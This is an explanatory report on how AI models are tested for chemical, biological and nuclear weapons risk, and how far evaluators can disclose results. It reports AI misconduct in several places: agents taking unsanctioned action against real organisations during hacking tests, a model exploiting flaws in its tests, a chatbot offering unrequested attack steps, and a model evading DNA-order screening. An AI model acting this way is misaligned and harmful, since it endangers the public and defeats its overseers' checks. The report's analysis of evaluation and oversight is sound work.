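There is a reasonable case for keeping transcripts and test questions secret, but not the framework itself. A document that sets out who decides, by what standard and how a company can object would not help anyone make a pathogen. The senators suggested an open answer with a secret annex, which would protect the hazardous parts. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked the White House in September to release only the framework. The government could also, at little risk, name the models it has tested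 and the subjects it tested them on.

### A chemistry test published by a company

A private partner released one set of results from CAISI's work. On 28 October, Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, published DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale AI had developed it with CAISI under a research agreement announced in February 2025. The government chose the subject, experts assembled the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level training checked them.

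FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models. They typically got half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. The models also differed markedly from experts in judging how dangerous a question was. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use for a question, it usually answered. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relation.

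Sehwag said the team wanted to know how much uplift a novice could get. The reported scores do not measure that, and neither did US AISI's question sets in 2024. A score of 67% might mean a great deal of help or very little, depending on how hard the answers are to look up. The finding about refusals is more useful because it concerns what the models did, but outsiders can't easily check it, since Scale keeps the data private. It is also a finding about chemistry, so it gives no indication of what CAISI has found in biology.

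### The British institute

UK AISI is much larger than CAISSI, its American counterpart. The Associated Press puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. In July, Transformer put CAISSI's funding at about $15 million and reported that UK AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The two budget ratios differ mainly because Transformer included half of a $10 million government loan. Both imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

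The British institute is also close to the prime minister and the security services. Transformer reports that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025, and that it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. It has still kept publishing, which weakens the claim that an American unit would have to stop publishing to gain influence. The comparison is imperfect, because the leading developers are American and a British official has less reason to protect their reputation. But UK AISI depends on the developers' consent for early access and, like CAISI, has no power to regulate them.

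In its work on hacking, UK AISI names models and reports what they did. It has published evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and a report that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. In 2026 the institute also disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine hacking tests. In October it published an examination of why Mythos 5 had done this.

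The UK AI Security Institute has disclosed less about biology than about hacking. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, drew on two years of evaluations to describe the overall direction of AI. But while its blog has posts on the hacking abilities of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, it has no equivalent posts on biology. The institute seems to be taking much the same approach as in 2024, when it withheld its biology findings on Sonnet and o1.

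UK AISI announced two biology studies on 26 October 2026, which concern protections and specialised tools. One tested whether developers can make protein models safer by removing hazardous data before training. The models were open-weight, so anyone can download and modify them. UK AISI found that the filtering reduced dangerous abilities without doing much damage to the others. But the protection would not necessarily survive fine-tuning, in which a user trains the model further on new data. Filtering alone may therefore not stop someone who has hazardous data and the skill to retrain the model.

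In the other study, the institute tested whether leading coding agents (AI models that write and run software) could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. Some developers restrict access to such tools and approve each user. If an agent can reconstruct a tool from the paper describing it, these restrictions protect much less than they appear to. The result also matters to people who review redactions.

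These studies give the public some information about safeguards, but neither required the institute to disclose how well a named company's chatbot can help with a weapon. Readers have to look for that in system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none from CAISI. It took this as a sign that the British institute had been better at the work, which may be right given the difference in staff. But the companies write the cards, and in 2025 Anthropic had credited both institutes with finding weaknesses. Readers cannot tell from the cards whether CAISI found problems in the newer models that it or the companies chose not to publish.

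## National laboratories and classified testing

The American testing unit is small, but it can call on the Department of Energy, which oversees 17 national laboratories. Some, such as Los Alamos in New Mexico, work on nuclear weapons and also do biology research. In a memorandum with the Commerce Department, the Department of Energy (2024) described what the laboratories could contribute to AI testing, including unique instruments and four of the world's ten fastest supercomputers.

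A laboratory's staff matter more than its computers for judging whether a chatbot helps with weapons. Los Alamos employs weapons experts with security clearances and has wet laboratories, where people handle cells and chemicals. Its testers can ask a model questions whose correct answers are classified, and can watch a novice try to follow the model's instructions at the bench. An AI company cannot lawfully look up the classified answers on its own.

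### What a cleared laboratory can say

Staff who see classified evidence may discuss it only with cleared people who need it for their work. The laboratory must review anything drawn from it before they publish. Even Los Alamos's press release announcing its work with OpenAI carries a number from the laboratory's system for approving public documents.

Removing secret facts from a text is fairly simple, but a verdict on a model can reveal sensitive information without containing any. If a laboratory announced that a chatbot's answers about one part of a bomb were accurate, anyone with access to the chatbot could ask the same questions and trust the replies. Correcting only the wrong answers would be no safer, because readers would take silence about the others as confirmation. A statement that testing took place is therefore the easiest to approve, though it is also the least useful.

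The law is strictest for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is "born secret", meaning it is classified as soon as someone writes it down, even if the writer has no clearance and used no secret sources. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), describes how John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate there, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 from public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. If a chatbot produced a similar design during testing, the company running the test might have no right to share it.

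No comparable statute covers biology. A government can classify its own threat assessments and defensive research, but scientists have published most of what they know about growing and altering pathogens. Companies could hire Gryphon and Relman without asking a weapons agency for permission. A national laboratory should therefore be free to say more about a biology test than about a nuclear one, unless its staff judged the model's answers against classified research. It may still withhold details it considers hazardous, but it can explain that decision and others can dispute it.

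### OpenAI and Los Alamos

On 10 July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a joint study. OpenAI (2024) planned to test how well GPT-4o, with voice and vision, could help experts and novices in a wet laboratory. The possible tasks were transformation (putting foreign genetic material into an organism), growing cells, and separating them in a centrifuge, all harmless procedures that would stand in for more dangerous ones. Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024) reported that OpenAI's earlier research had found a "mild uplift" from GPT-4 on written tasks, but describing a procedure is easier than carrying it out. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) assigned the work to a new group it had set up to study AI risks.

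The laboratory published results 17 months later, on a smaller scale than the announcement suggested. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study with ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a wet laboratory, and no experts. The team had dropped voice and vision because volunteers in early trials found them distracting and the model repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had none.

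The team randomly assigned five people to use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five to use the internet alone. Everyone had to put a supplied piece of DNA into *E. coli* bacteria, grow them, and make them produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. The work took three days, and each person could try twice. A mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass, then showed whether the bacteria had produced proinsulin.

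| Result | o1 and internet (5 people) | Internet only (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 | 1 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 | 3 |
| Proinsulin confirmed | 3 | 2 |

With so few people, the apparent uplift in the first row could easily be luck. Four of the ten finished on the first attempt. If o1 had made no difference, at least three of those four would have been in the o1 group about 26% of the time by chance. For the last row, the equivalent figure is 50%. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledged that the study was too small for statistically significant results, and concluded only that the results were consistent with uplift.

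The design also made uplift hard to detect. Biologists helped participants who got stuck, including those without o1, and the task was easy enough that most of the internet group eventually finished it. Employees of a weapons laboratory who have completed its safety training may not be much like the isolated amateur the team had in mind.

The team argued that people vary too much for studies of this kind to aim for statistical significance, and that the studies should instead record in detail how participants use the model. Their observations partly support this. The trouble with the red button suggested that a model could hinder misuse by refusing to explain how to operate particular machines. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it gives dangerous uplift, and detailed descriptions can't establish that if the groups are too small. The team did recommend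 larger trials, perhaps run by several institutions together, but thought these would take too long to repeat for every new model.

Los Alamos National Laboratory had already made a stronger claim in a July 2025 newsletter item, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research*, where it wrote that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". The item gave no numbers, so for five months readers could not see how thin the evidence was. The paper, by contrast, lists the outcome for every participant, so readers can catch a mistake in the text, where the team counted one internet user who succeeded on the second attempt although their table shows two.

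Many universities have the bacteria, equipment and novices needed to repeat the study. Classification was not an obstacle, and the study did not require a weapons laboratory.

### Anthropic and the nuclear agency

In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, began testing whether Anthropic's models would give people dangerous nuclear information. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the agency started with Claude 3 Sonnet, and a pilot programme running to the following February let it test Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment. The company did not publish the findings, but said it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that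 they could run their own tests.

On 21 August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. The company said the NNSA had spent a year trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude and had then written a list of signs that a conversation was about developing nuclear weapons rather than about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's staff, who used it to build the classifier.

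Testing the classifier was difficult because Anthropic would not share its users' conversations and the agency could not share its secrets. The agency supplied example prompts, which Anthropic used to generate artificial test cases (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). Anthropic ran these through the classifier, and the agency checked the labels. They then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

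The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. The missed weapons prompts were 3.8% of the whole set and 5.2% of the weapons prompts, so weapons prompts made up about 73% of the set (3.8 divided by 5.2), and about 80 of the 300 prompts were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of harmless prompts would still have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of 80, so the perfect score on harmless prompts does not rule out a false positive rate of a few percent.

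False alarms matter more in real use, where dangerous requests are rare. If one nuclear conversation in 100 were dangerous, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about as many false alarms as true alarms. Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, though a second program that reviewed flagged conversations together classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic said the classifier performed well in real use but gave no error rates.

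All these figures come from Anthropic, and the agency's own statements were much less specific. In November 2024 Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, told Axios that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation" and that testing AI for nuclear risks was a national security imperative. She did not say whether Claude had produced anything dangerous during the tests or whether the testers were worried.

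Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, dismissed the company's promise as security theatre. She argued that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude was never trained on nuclear secrets, it has none for a classifier to protect. Her challenge is fair, since the company published no evidence of danger. But Phillips had seen no secrets either, and the government still thought the design he assembled from public sources was worth classifying. The public does not know whether Claude could do something similar, though the NNSA's testers presumably do.

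The partnership's future became uncertain in February 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over its military uses. The following month, an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The quoted statement does not make clear whether NNSA would keep testing Claude.

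### What carries over to biology

Anthropic presented the project as a model for other areas of national security, and its method could work for biology. Government experts could write a list of warning signs that contains no secrets, the company could build a filter from it, and both could test the filter on artificial conversations. Neither would have to show the other its most sensitive material.

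Separating dangerous requests from legitimate ones would be much harder in biology than for nuclear weapons. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to build a nuclear weapon, but many biologists have good reasons to ask how a virus spreads or escapes immunity. The worrying requests in Anthropic's misuse report also came from working scientists. A biology filter would probably produce more false alarms or miss more dangerous requests.

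Missing a dangerous conversation could also matter more for biological weapons than for nuclear ones. Someone with a good nuclear bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium, which governments guard. Romero-Severson and colleagues pointed out that biological threats involve naturally abundant materials and common equipment, and that skill is one of the main barriers for a novice. A model that supplied the skill would therefore remove more of an attacker's obstacles.

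The case for secrecy is weaker in biology, however. Almost no one outside the NNSA has the knowledge to judge a model's answer about nuclear weapons, so the public has to accept the agency's assessment or go without one. Many university biologists could judge an answer about a virus, and a laboratory could let several of them read the transcripts under a confidentiality agreement.

### The TRAINS taskforce

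The government also has a standing taskforce for tests of this kind, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which US AISI set up in November 2024 with itself as chair. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members were the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is one of the ten, according to its *PNNL Joins the Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce* (2024). The members jointly develop tests and assess risks, and their remit covers chemical and biological security, nuclear weapons and hacking.

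In May 2026 NIST added a note that the TRAINS taskforce had continued to expand and included more than ten agencies. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that month. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that the agreements support testing in classified settings and let evaluators from across the government take part through TRAINS. Developers often supply models with fewer safeguards, or none, for such tests.

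The taskforce was active in the spring of 2026, but its status since then is unclear. NIST last updated its page on the taskforce before the reported instruction to CAISI to stop publishing, and before the June order put other agencies in charge of hacking tests. The page doesn't include any findings or the name of any model the taskforce has tested. Outsiders can learn which departments joined, but not whether any of them has examined a model's ability to help with biological weapons.

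### Partners as checkers

The laboratories that check AI models also work with the companies that make them, and buy their products. Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, which has nearly 10,000 employees, and at Lawrence Berkeley when Trump issued his order, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). OpenAI listed the Los Alamos study first among its work with the national laboratories, in a document celebrating AI's potential for science and economic growth. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described the nuclear testing partnership as a search for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments, which would help Anthropic sell to the government.

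A laboratory in this position might play down a problem to keep its access to new models, or exaggerate one to win funding for research into AI risk. The Los Alamos newsletter overstated uplift, which does not suggest that the laboratory was protecting its partner, although a company might not object to a claim that its product can teach people genetic engineering. The error is at least as likely to have come from an overworked press office as from bias.

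Political pressure can also favor a finding of danger. The laboratories answer to a department that takes orders from the president, and in 2026 the president was publicly attacking Anthropic. If the NNSA had announced that spring that Claude was dangerous, readers would have had good reason to wonder whether the finding came from the testers or the White House.

Los Alamos took some sensible precautions. It paid for the study from its own research budget, an ethics board approved the design, and the authors disclosed that OpenAI had supplied the models and technical help. They could easily have stated whether OpenAI could ask for changes before publication, but they did not.

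Readers can't examine the evidence behind a classified test, so someone with clearance has to examine it for them. Cleared oversight boards do this for intelligence agencies. The Energy Department has many cleared scientists, so it could also ask a second laboratory to examine the records of the laboratory that ran the test. Ideally the second laboratory would not use the developer's models, though such a laboratory may be increasingly hard to find.

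## Evaluators hired by developers and what their contracts let them say

An evaluator working for an AI company usually needs the company's approval to publish findings about secret evidence, just as a national laboratory needs the government's. The evaluator's contract is usually not public, though OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (19 November 2025). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of evaluation projects in Africa and of international joint tests, had to judge access and independence from outward signs because the contract terms were undisclosed.

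OpenAI wrote that its testers sign non-disclosure agreements and that it reviews and approves what they publish, to protect confidential information and check the facts. It offers all of them money or free use of its models, though some decline. It said that this compensation never depends on the results.

### The contract, clause by clause

The contract's definition of confidential information covers whatever the tester learns about OpenAI's business, products and research. It also covers the terms of the contract and the "Supplier Work Product". The excerpts don't define that term, but it evidently includes the tester's own results. The tester's scores, transcripts and draft report are therefore OpenAI's confidential information from the start. The definition excludes information that is already public, that the tester already had, or that came from someone entitled to share it. If OpenAI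 publishes a score in a system card, the score is no longer confidential, but the analysis behind it still is.

The publication clause partly relaxes these restrictions by letting testers use their work for research and academic publication on three conditions: the use is not commercial, it discloses no confidential information without written permission, and OpenAI approves the text in writing before any publication or disclosure. The clause sets no deadline for OpenAI's decision and does not limit its grounds for refusing. The post mentions only confidentiality and accuracy as grounds, but accuracy can be a matter of opinion. Anthropic and Esvelt, for example, disagreed about whether a toxin recipe from Claude was close to usable, and a company in such a dispute could sincerely regard the tester's view as a factual error.

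Even after OpenAI releases a model, evaluators may have to keep some of their results confidential. The same clause makes the outputs of "Non-Public Models" confidential, along with any work based on them, and a model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the date the tester wants to publish. The definition also covers "versions and snapshots", and evaluators often test versions that the public never gets, such as early snapshots and helpful-only models, which answer even harmful requests. Read literally, the clause keeps results from those versions confidential after the launch. In biology, these results may matter most because they show what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

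Another excerpt ends confidentiality two years after the information is disclosed, except for trade secrets. It also exempts noncommercial research on the publicly available version from confidentiality, but expressly excludes results from any other version. This excerpt refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party" where the others refer to a "Supplier", so it probably comes from a different kind of agreement. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative and does not explain which testers sign which terms, so the two-year limit may not apply to paid evaluators.

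The same excerpt allows disclosures that a law or court requires, provided the tester tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceeding. None of the excerpts lets a tester volunteer a warning to a government. Whistleblower laws might protect someone who did so, but a small firm would want a lawyer's opinion first.

### An example of alarming uplift

Suppose OpenAI hires a firm in March to test a helpful-only version of an unreleased model. The firm asks 20 novices to plan a laboratory procedure that stands in for making a dangerous virus, and gives ten of them the model. Experts judge the plans of eight novices with the model workable, compared with two of the ten without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would arise by chance about 1% of the time. OpenAI releases the model in June, with safeguards.

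| When | What the firm could probably say without approval | What would still need approval |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Nothing about the result, or even that it is worried | Everything it learned from the test |
| After release | Results of a new test on the public version, and any figure OpenAI has published | The March result |
| After two years | The March result, if the two-year clause applies and the result is not a trade secret | The March result, if the clause does not apply |

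The middle row could mislead the public. The released model may refuse to help with the procedure, so novices who use it might do no better than those who don't. If the firm published only this second test, readers would see a reassuring result while the firm knew of an alarming one. Publishing nothing might be better, although readers could not tell whether the firm had found nothing or was withholding a result.

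Two years is also a long time to delay such a warning. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, had early access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and by 26 June OpenAI was releasing its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the first customers. By the time the clause expired, the March result would apply to a model that few people still used.

The approval clause is not a ban in practice, since OpenAI's post lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that appeared after its review. But none of the three was mainly about biology. The public sees only what OpenAI approved, so nobody outside can count the reports it refused or the sentences testers removed to get approval.

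### SecureBio's principles and the AEF-1 standard

Fifteen days after OpenAI's post, a network of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum issued its own standard. The standard is titled *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, according to *Governance*, a page by Transluce, the nonprofit that founded and chairs the Forum. Transluce's launch invitation, *AI Evaluator Forum*, listed speakers from SecureBio, METR and RAND. SecureBio helped write the standard and describes how it meets each part in a statement of its principles.

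SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and wording of its public reports. It asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, and states in the report which versions it got and whether its access was good enough. It accepts money from some developers to cover its costs, but never funding that depends on the results. It promises to disclose in every public report whether the developer paid.

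Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information for SecureBio to redact, but they have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". SecureBio promises to state whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. This is useful because readers usually can't tell whether a redaction hides the name of a virus or the main result.

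SecureBio also decides for itself what is too hazardous to publish. It checks the material against a list of prompts that it thinks models should refuse, or consults people in universities, civil society and government. Under these principles, a developer could not hide a poor result by claiming that the material is too dangerous to publish.

### Where the two sets of terms conflict

OpenAI's contract requires testers to get its written approval before publishing anything, while SecureBio says it controls its own reports. Both can be true only as long as OpenAI approves whatever SecureBio decides to publish. The two also seem to define "confidential" differently. SecureBio would let a developer remove confidential business information, which sounds like a narrow exception for things such as product plans. Under OpenAI's definition, the exception would cover every result from an unreleased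 version, including the unfavourable findings that SecureBio refuses to hide. SecureBio's promise to disclose its funding may also conflict with OpenAI's contract, since the price is presumably one of the terms the contract keeps secret.

No public document resolves the conflict. SecureBio may have negotiated better terms than those OpenAI published, or OpenAI may never have withheld approval from it, but neither organization has confirmed either explanation. In a dispute, a court would presumably give more weight to a signed contract than to a statement of principles.

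OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends that a report state the claim being tested, the exact system, the time and money spent, the methods of elicitation, and the checks made for anything that might distort the score. It cites METR's test of GPT-5.4, in which the length of task the model could handle fell from about 13 hours to about 6 once METR excluded successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests. A report that met these recommendations would be much easier to judge. But the playbook makes the details subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns" and, like earlier documents, does not settle who may hold a report back.

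In September the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with continuing access to its systems. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators keep "full editorial control" and be open about their access and the broader terms of the evaluation. Taken at face value, those conditions rule out approval clauses and secret contracts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the two sides agree on access and independence before work begins, so that a company cannot restrict access once an evaluator finds something worrying. It also warns that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's notes or records could undermine the assessment. These are proposals for future agreements and do not show what evaluators have already signed.

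### SecureBio's report on GPT-5.6 Sol

SecureBio's published work is the best available evidence of whether it follows its principles. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a summary of a longer technical report, OpenAI turned off its biological content filters for the tests and supplied a "railfree" (helpful-only) version of the model. OpenAI suggested ways to get the model's best performance, and SecureBio kept control of its methods.

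GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than any individual expert who had taken it. Experts with web access had averaged 22.1%. The test has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, many on know-how that scientists learn at the bench. GPT-5.5 had scored 52.0% in April, so the new model gained about two points, or six or seven questions. The larger jump, from the scores of human experts to those of chatbots, came several models earlier.

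The Virology Capabilities Test leaves out overtly hazardous material, so a high score indicates that the model could help a virologist fix a failed experiment, not that it could help someone make a weapon. SecureBio tested that more directly in other tasks. In most attempts at one task, the railfree version found a way past a commercial program that screens synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences, though SecureBio described the method as already known and inconvenient to carry out. In another, the model rebuilt published biological AI tools from the papers describing them and recovered 82% of the tools' performance on average. This result bears on whether developers can protect such tools by restricting access, which UK AISI studied that autumn. SecureBio's scientists also judged that the model gave experts "meaningful" uplift, but the summary describes no comparison group working without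 it.

SecureBio tested the safeguards separately, after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group of organisations. The model refused 66% of high-risk prompts and responded to 99% of safe ones. SecureBio called both kinds of behaviour correct, referring to the decision to refuse or answer and not to the accuracy of the answers.

The 66% is a poor score, since the best models refuse more than 90%. How poor depends on which prompts SecureBio counted as "high-risk", which the summary does not make clear. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the test has 249 prompts that a model should refuse for everyone and 149 that it should refuse for the general public but may answer for verified researchers. If "high-risk" covers both groups, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse about 135 of 398 prompts. If it covers only the first, the model failed to refuse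 about 85 of the 249 prompts that it should refuse for every user.

The refusal score also has limits that apply to every model. SecureBio did not yet grade the quality of the answers, so a vague reply and a detailed one could count as the same failure. It had not yet added jailbreaks to the test, so a determined user might get more out of the model than the score suggests. Companies also change their filters without notice. Over three months, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro became almost 30% more likely to refuse dangerous prompts, while two other companies' models became less likely to refuse them.

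SecureBio published the 66% figure, which is some evidence of its independence. Its published findings from the railfree version are better evidence, because the public never received that version, and under the contract terms OpenAI published, SecureBio would have needed written approval to describe it. Either OpenAI approved some unflattering material or SecureBio had less restrictive terms. Either way, the public learned about a weakness that OpenAI would probably have preferred not to publicize.

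SecureBio withheld the details of the screening method, the name of the program the model evaded, and the hazardous answers the model sometimes gave, such as an analysis of which viral mutations might help cause a pandemic. It shares its safeguard prompts only with AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers. Withholding all this is reasonable, and an outsider can still follow the argument. But the summary does not state whether the omissions affect the conclusions. It also omits the dates of access and whether OpenAI paid, so a reader would have to look for those facts in the full technical report.

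The earlier report on GPT-5.5 includes more of this information. SecureBio had access from 2 to 9 April 2026, and three of its scientists spent about 22 hours questioning two versions of the model. The report makes its redactions visible by quoting one of the model's refusals with phrases such as "[dual-use objective]" in place of the hazardous words. Readers can still see that the model declined to recommend a tool for a dangerous purpose and then named several suitable ones.

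Publishing both reports also lets readers compare them. In April, GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on World-Class Bio, a test of rare specialist knowledge. In the summary on GPT-5.6 Sol, the new model scored 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies about 59% for the older model. SecureBio had tested a pre-release version in April, and a later version or a different setup could explain the six-point gap. Whatever the cause, a pre-release score may not hold for the product that customers get.

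### The experts who spoke to The New York Times

Individual consultants can have a harder time than organisations. In April 2026 a small group of biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies spoke to The New York Times. One was Relman, who had tested the chatbot that planned the release of a treatment-resistant pathogen. According to SFist, a San Francisco news site that summarised the article, the chatbot identified a weakness in a major transit system and added steps he had not requested. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he told the newspaper.

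Relman could describe the conversation in general terms and criticise the company's later safeguards, but his confidentiality agreement barred him from naming the company. As a result, other scientists could not test the same product with similar questions, and officials could not ask the company what it had fixed.

The companies' replies were also less useful because Relman's client was not named. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic played down the danger in general terms and said they were strengthening their safeguards, but none of them had to respond to Relman's conversation. His client may be one of the three or a company that never commented.

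Relman's account is also weak evidence of uplift. He is an expert who could recognise a good plan, and nobody tested whether a novice could have carried it out. Experts told the Times that an attack would still take considerable skill. OpenAI has tried to measure the difference between experts and novices by asking experts to use helpful-only versions of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent on scenarios of their own, then score how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. The novice score is still an expert's guess about someone else, but scores from several experts on the same model are better evidence than one expert's account of a single night. OpenAI wrote the published account of the exercise, which appears in its system cards.

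### The method review of gpt-oss

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer cannot take it back or stop them from retraining it. OpenAI therefore wanted to know whether someone with bad intentions could train its open-weight models, gpt-oss, to reach the danger level its safety framework calls "High" capability in biology or hacking. It tried to do so itself, using what it calls adversarial fine-tuning, and hired outside experts to review this work rather than run their own evaluations.

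The review lasted several weeks. OpenAI showed the reviewers records of the model's attempts at the tests and details of the training, and collected their recommendations in a structured form. It changed the final training process in response. In its paper and system card, it recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. OpenAI argued that few outsiders had the computers or skills to repeat such large experiments, so outside reviewers' time was better spent checking its methods.

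The argument is fair, but it limits what the reviewers could vouch for. *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the AI companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes between outsiders who confirm a developer's work, those who test the model with their own methods, and those who lend expertise the developer lacks. The gpt-oss review is the first type. As the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, a review of methods can't catch errors that emerge only when someone runs the tests. If OpenAI's engineers had made a mistake in the training code, the reviewers could easily have approved a sound plan that OpenAI had carried out badly.

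The public list of accepted and rejected advice is better than most of what companies publish about outside reviews because readers can judge OpenAI's reasons for rejecting a recommendation. Releasing the weights also helps, because a university or government with enough computing power could repeat the fine-tuning without a contract or anyone's approval. Outsiders cannot do this with GPT-5.6 Sol. The companies' later practice of letting outsiders read redacted and unredacted risk reports offers no comparable way to check the results independently.

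### Repeat business in a small market

Few organisations can do this work. The Frontier Model Forum wrote that experts who know both biology and how to draw out a model's abilities remain scarce. Besides SecureBio, evaluators include Signature Science and Deloitte, the accounting and consulting company that took over Gryphon Scientific, Casagrande's old firm. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum calls for embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the developer. A specialist nonprofit can meet that condition more easily than a consulting company with many clients.

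Paying evaluators the same whatever they find is a sensible rule, but they may still hope to be hired again. A developer that dislikes a report can pay for it in full and choose someone else for the next model. Bak-Coleman (2026), a critic of the Forum, makes this point in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* with an invented evaluator who writes a favourable report because he fears that the company will not invite him back. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address the pressure evaluators face to secure future access, and that its check on their employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.

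Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California State Assembly member behind two new state laws on AI auditors, sees a possible conflict of interest in evaluators signing contracts with the companies they test. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies. As a remedy, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the companies pay into a common fund.

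Evaluators paid from a common fund would still have ties to the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, has already supported the development of the Virology Capabilities Test through its AI Safety Fund, according to its *Latest from the FMF*. The support does not seem to have made the test lenient, since it produced some of the most worrying published scores about the companies' products. In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objected more broadly that the Forum's twelve members share donors and staff with one another and with the AI industry. Shared donors are a weaker form of control than a contract, and donors who worry about catastrophe might prefer alarming findings to reassuring ones. However, the members wrote the standard they use to call themselves independent.

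Evaluators also have some power over developers, because a developer that wants a credible biology test has few to choose from. Dropping SecureBio after a bad report would also look very bad if it became public. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol within months of reporting that GPT-5.5 could still give useful information while refusing a request, so that criticism did not prevent it from getting the next job. SecureBio ended the later summary by thanking OpenAI's team and looking forward to further work with AI companies, which is both ordinary politeness and typical of a supplier writing to a customer. If developers published a list of every evaluator they had hired and stopped hiring, readers could at least check whether developers tended to drop the critical ones. Neither OpenAI's published terms nor SecureBio's principles call for such a list.

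## Why a finding of no meaningful uplift is hard to certify

Developers would most like an outside evaluator to state that their model gives no meaningful uplift. Even an evaluator with full access and no approval clause would find that statement hard to justify. The evidence would come from comparing people who had a chatbot with people who had only the internet, and such a comparison can easily miss a real difference.

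An experiment can miss a real effect. The risk depends on its statistical power, which is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose a chatbot doubles the share of novices who can complete a laboratory procedure, from 5% to 10%. In a trial with 20 people in each group, researchers should expect two successes with the chatbot and one without. That difference could easily be due to chance, so they would report that it was not statistically significant. They would almost certainly have reported no significant difference if the chatbot had been useless, too.

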